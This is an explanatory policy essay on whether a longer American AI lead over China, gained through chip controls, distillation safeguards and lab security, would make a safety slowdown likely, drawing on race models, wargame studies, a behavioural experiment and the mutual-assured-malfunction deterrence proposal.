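
Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the AI policy institute GovAI, doubts that Americans would ever use their lead to slow down. On a visit to Washington, Qian heard from several people that tighter chip controls and measures against distillation would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down. When Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. American policy seemed to imply that a larger lead is always better.

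Qian thinks the reason is anxiety. Chinese models consistently test months behind American ones, but people who fear losing to China turn to other comparisons, such as talent, electricity or how widely businesses use AI. Some of these comparisons are misleading. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Prominent researchers have gone home to China, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025. Extending the lead of American models from seven months to 13 will not reassure someone who worries about electricity or talent.

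Remarks by American leaders fit Qian's account. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "So really, every month counts". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". People who believe that every month counts have little reason to slow down, even with a larger lead.

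Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America's advantage in computing power gives it a lead of one to two years, and argues that safety rules would cause too short a delay to matter. If this is right, a longer lead would strengthen the case for such rules.

### What a slowdown would do to Chinese developers

Amodei's limit assumes that Chinese developers would continue at their own speed. But if they depend on American work, an American slowdown would slow them too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives this as one reason to set domestic rules before seeking an international agreement. ChinaTalk examines two kinds of slowdown and concludes that the United States could probably keep its lead under either.

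In the first, Washington restricts what companies can use, for example by limiting their computing power or their use of AI to automate research. Each further improvement in a model requires multiplying the computing power, so a company that gives up a large share of it loses less progress than one might expect. If each doubling is worth 3.25 months, as IFP's figures imply, a company that gave up half its computing power would lose 3.25 months of its lead. A company that gave up three-quarters would lose 6.5 months, which would almost eliminate a seven-month lead but leave seven months of a 13.5-month lead. These figures are based on past progress, when people did most of the research. If AI is now speeding up its own development, companies that restrict its use in research could lose much more.

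In the second, companies keep building but hold each new model for an extra six months of safety tests. This delays the public's access to new abilities without slowing their development. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for unreleased models, so a Chinese model seven months behind the best released American model is nine months behind the best unreleased one. The table shows how far behind Chinese developers would be before the delay and 13 months after it began, under three assumptions about how they work.

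| Assumption about Chinese developers | Months behind the best released American model | Months behind the best unreleased one |
|---|---|---|
| They match every American model seven months after its release | 7 before, 7 after | 9 before, 15 after |
| They learn nothing from American releases but are only seven months behind | 7 before, 1 after | 9 before, 9 after |
| Better security has cut them off, and the gap has grown to 13.5 months | 13.5 before, 7.5 after | 15.5 before, 15.5 after |

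Developers who depend on American releases would seem to catch up at first. For six months they would still be learning from models released before the delay, and they would come within a month of the best one. Then they would run out of new models to learn from, and the gap would grow back to seven months. In the meantime, officials who looked only at released models might cancel the delay because they thought it had erased the lead.

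The first and third assumptions produce almost the same gap between the best models in existence, 15 months and 15.5 months. So if Chinese developers depend completely on American releases, delaying those releases by six months lengthens the lead about as much as stopping Chinese developers from learning from American work. Doing both would not combine the gains, because developers who learn nothing from American models lose nothing when releases are delayed. Similarly, better security gives the United States more time for a real slowdown, but it also makes Chinese developers less likely to slow down when American ones do.

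Chinese developers do their own research and also learn from American models, so the truth is probably somewhere between the first two assumptions. Security would still matter during a delay, because spies would have much more reason to steal the best unreleased model's weights if it were 15 months ahead of China's instead of nine.

### What each side knows about the other

Better security may also hide a country's progress from its rival, which may then assume the worst. American scientists built the atomic bomb partly because they could not tell how close Germany was to having one. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) report in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the physicist Edward Teller privately urged the government to delay for more calculations because he feared a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Albert Einstein later said he would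 have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse.

But knowing more about a rival can also increase the danger. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability x between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

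If the teams know each other's abilities, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance. This supports Amodei, since a larger lead leads to more safety. But the leader in the model always uses its lead for safety, and Qian doubts that the United States would do so.

Teams take the greatest risks when they discover they are nearly level. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams. A high μ means that ability matters more than cutting corners.

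| Conditions | Chance of disaster if no team knows any ability | If each knows only its own | If each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong enmity, ability matters more (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Weaker enmity, ability matters less (e = 0.5, μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Learning about the rival makes the race more dangerous under the first set of conditions and safer under the second. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, an effect their model leaves out.

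Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model, so the team with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. Its chance of winning is 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead)), where m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance when m is 1 and a 98% chance when m is 20. They found that the race is safer when both sides know each other's abilities than when each knows only its own, unless m is high. On this model, people have a reason to keep progress secret if they think every month counts, and to share information about it if they think luck matters a great deal.

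To agree on a slowdown, each side also needs to know whether the other has slowed down. In January 2026, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said they would favor slowing or pausing if their competitors did the same. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) modeled two companies in that position and noted that the model might also apply to the United States and China. In their model, if each sees immediately when the other stops, they will not race forever. If each finds out only after a long delay, the one that stops first may lose too much before its rival responds, so both may keep going until disaster strikes. For example, if Beijing needed a year to confirm that American companies had stopped, a seven-month American lead would be gone before China considered stopping.

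Faster detection does not always help. When the two companies trust each other only moderately, it can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. When trust is so low that each thinks the other will probably never stop, both race until a disaster happens.

Hiding an AI project makes a slowdown harder to agree on, because the other government has to know that the project exists and whether it has stopped. Protecting the project's technical secrets need not have this effect, since the other government doesn't have to know how the models work. Once someone had built the necessary equipment, inspectors could use chip counts or hashed records to confirm that a company was complying while it kept its weights and training methods secret.

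### Whether a rival that is far behind takes more risks

A long American lead might prompt Beijing to take more risks to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a country would use a new technology before learning how to make it safe. If the two countries are only moderately hostile, or the lagging one is not very capable, the lagging country holds back unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarizing an earlier version of this work, report that a larger gap reduces the danger when hostility is low but increases it when hostility is high. A lead "as large as possible" might therefore give American companies more time to be careful while making Chinese ones more reckless.

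*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that the prospects for a pause also depend on how sure both countries are that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is possible. If both are sure and neither fears a catastrophe enough to pause, the one behind becomes desperate and the one ahead overconfident. Moderate doubt makes a pause rational in more cases, because neither country can be sure that it would gain anything by racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that one country's decision to race makes the other more likely to race, so an open campaign for the largest possible lead could make China less likely to slow down.

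*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game that simulates an AI race, held from September 2020 to July 2024. Players usually form four teams, two governments and two companies, which develop AI and can act in secret. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. Teams also deceived each other, for example by signing a treaty to limit research and then continuing the research in secret. Governments that began negotiating only near the end of the game usually failed to find satisfactory terms, and hurried agreements often collapsed into cyberattacks or military conflict. Good outcomes were most likely when players recognized the danger early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on rigorous verification.

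These games are weak evidence about real governments. The three people who ran them had also designed the game, decided what happened when players acted, and helped write the study. They had written reports on only 17 of the 43 games, so they relied heavily on memory. The rules gave each team "cyber power" to spend, which encouraged theft. The study doesn't compare these games with ones in which theft was impossible, so it can't show whether better security would have made the agreements last.

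*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) describes a more controlled test. It analyzes the choices of 338 people recruited online, who played in pairs as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and earned more right away. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending in each further round, and the player in front won a prize. But a winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything, with a maximum chance of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds had a 40% chance of losing everything.

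Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each player's general attitude to risk would matter. Neither prediction came true. They then looked for other patterns and found that players tended to copy each other. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, that player's odds of choosing unsafe development next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe development.

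The effect of falling behind is less certain. In one of the two most complete analyses, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third after both players had chosen safe development. In the other, the effect was smaller and not statistically significant. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, the estimated odds of another unsafe choice fell slightly with each step behind. The researchers found these patterns only after their predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them.

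The experiment also did not test secrecy, since players could see each other's choices and progress. A player's unsafe choices endangered only that player's own winnings, whereas an AI disaster could harm both countries. If governments copy each other as these players did, China would be more likely to slow down in response to an American slowdown it could see than to a hidden one.

### Espionage and sabotage as a deterrent

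Very good security could also remove a restraint on both countries. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction, modeled on nuclear deterrence. Under this doctrine, if a country tried to gain decisive power through AI, its rivals would discover the project through espionage, then sabotage it, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by striking its data centers. Expecting this, no country would try. The doctrine works only if each side can spy on the other's projects and damage them. If American companies kept out every Chinese spy, Beijing would lose its early warning and might attack sooner, fearing that the United States was close to decisive power.

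Protection against theft only partly conflicts with this doctrine. A company could stop a rival from copying its weights while its power supply and buildings remained vulnerable, and satellites would still reveal large data centers. But measures that keep out thieves would also keep out spies who only want to know what the company's chips are training, so the two governments would have to agree on another way to check.

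Sabotage is also a dangerous basis for stability. A bid for dominance may look much like ordinary commercial progress, so a government could strike because of a misunderstanding. In the games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues reviewed, the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. The prospect of such an attack had not deterred the winner from racing.

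### The assumptions that decide the matter

Amodei's case is strongest if Chinese developers would make steady progress without American help, since the United States could then slow down only by using up its lead. The delays at Z.ai and Moonshot in November suggest that they depend somewhat on that help, but so far the safeguards against distillation seem to have set Chinese developers back by about a month. If the next Chinese models fall much further behind, the American lead will be longer, but an American slowdown will do less to slow China.

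The effect of better security also depends on how hostile the two countries are and how much a small lead is worth. A longer lead makes it easier for both to be careful when hostility is low, but when it is high, the country behind may take more risks. Security at American companies cannot prevent an accident in a Chinese laboratory.

Even in the most favorable case, the United States has to be willing to use the extra time to slow down. Congress could answer Qian's question in advance by requiring companies to slow down whenever independent tests show a lead above a set length. If that length were nine months and better security extended the lead to 13.5 months, companies would have 4.5 months for safety work. Without such a rule, officials could choose to protect the longer lead instead of using it.
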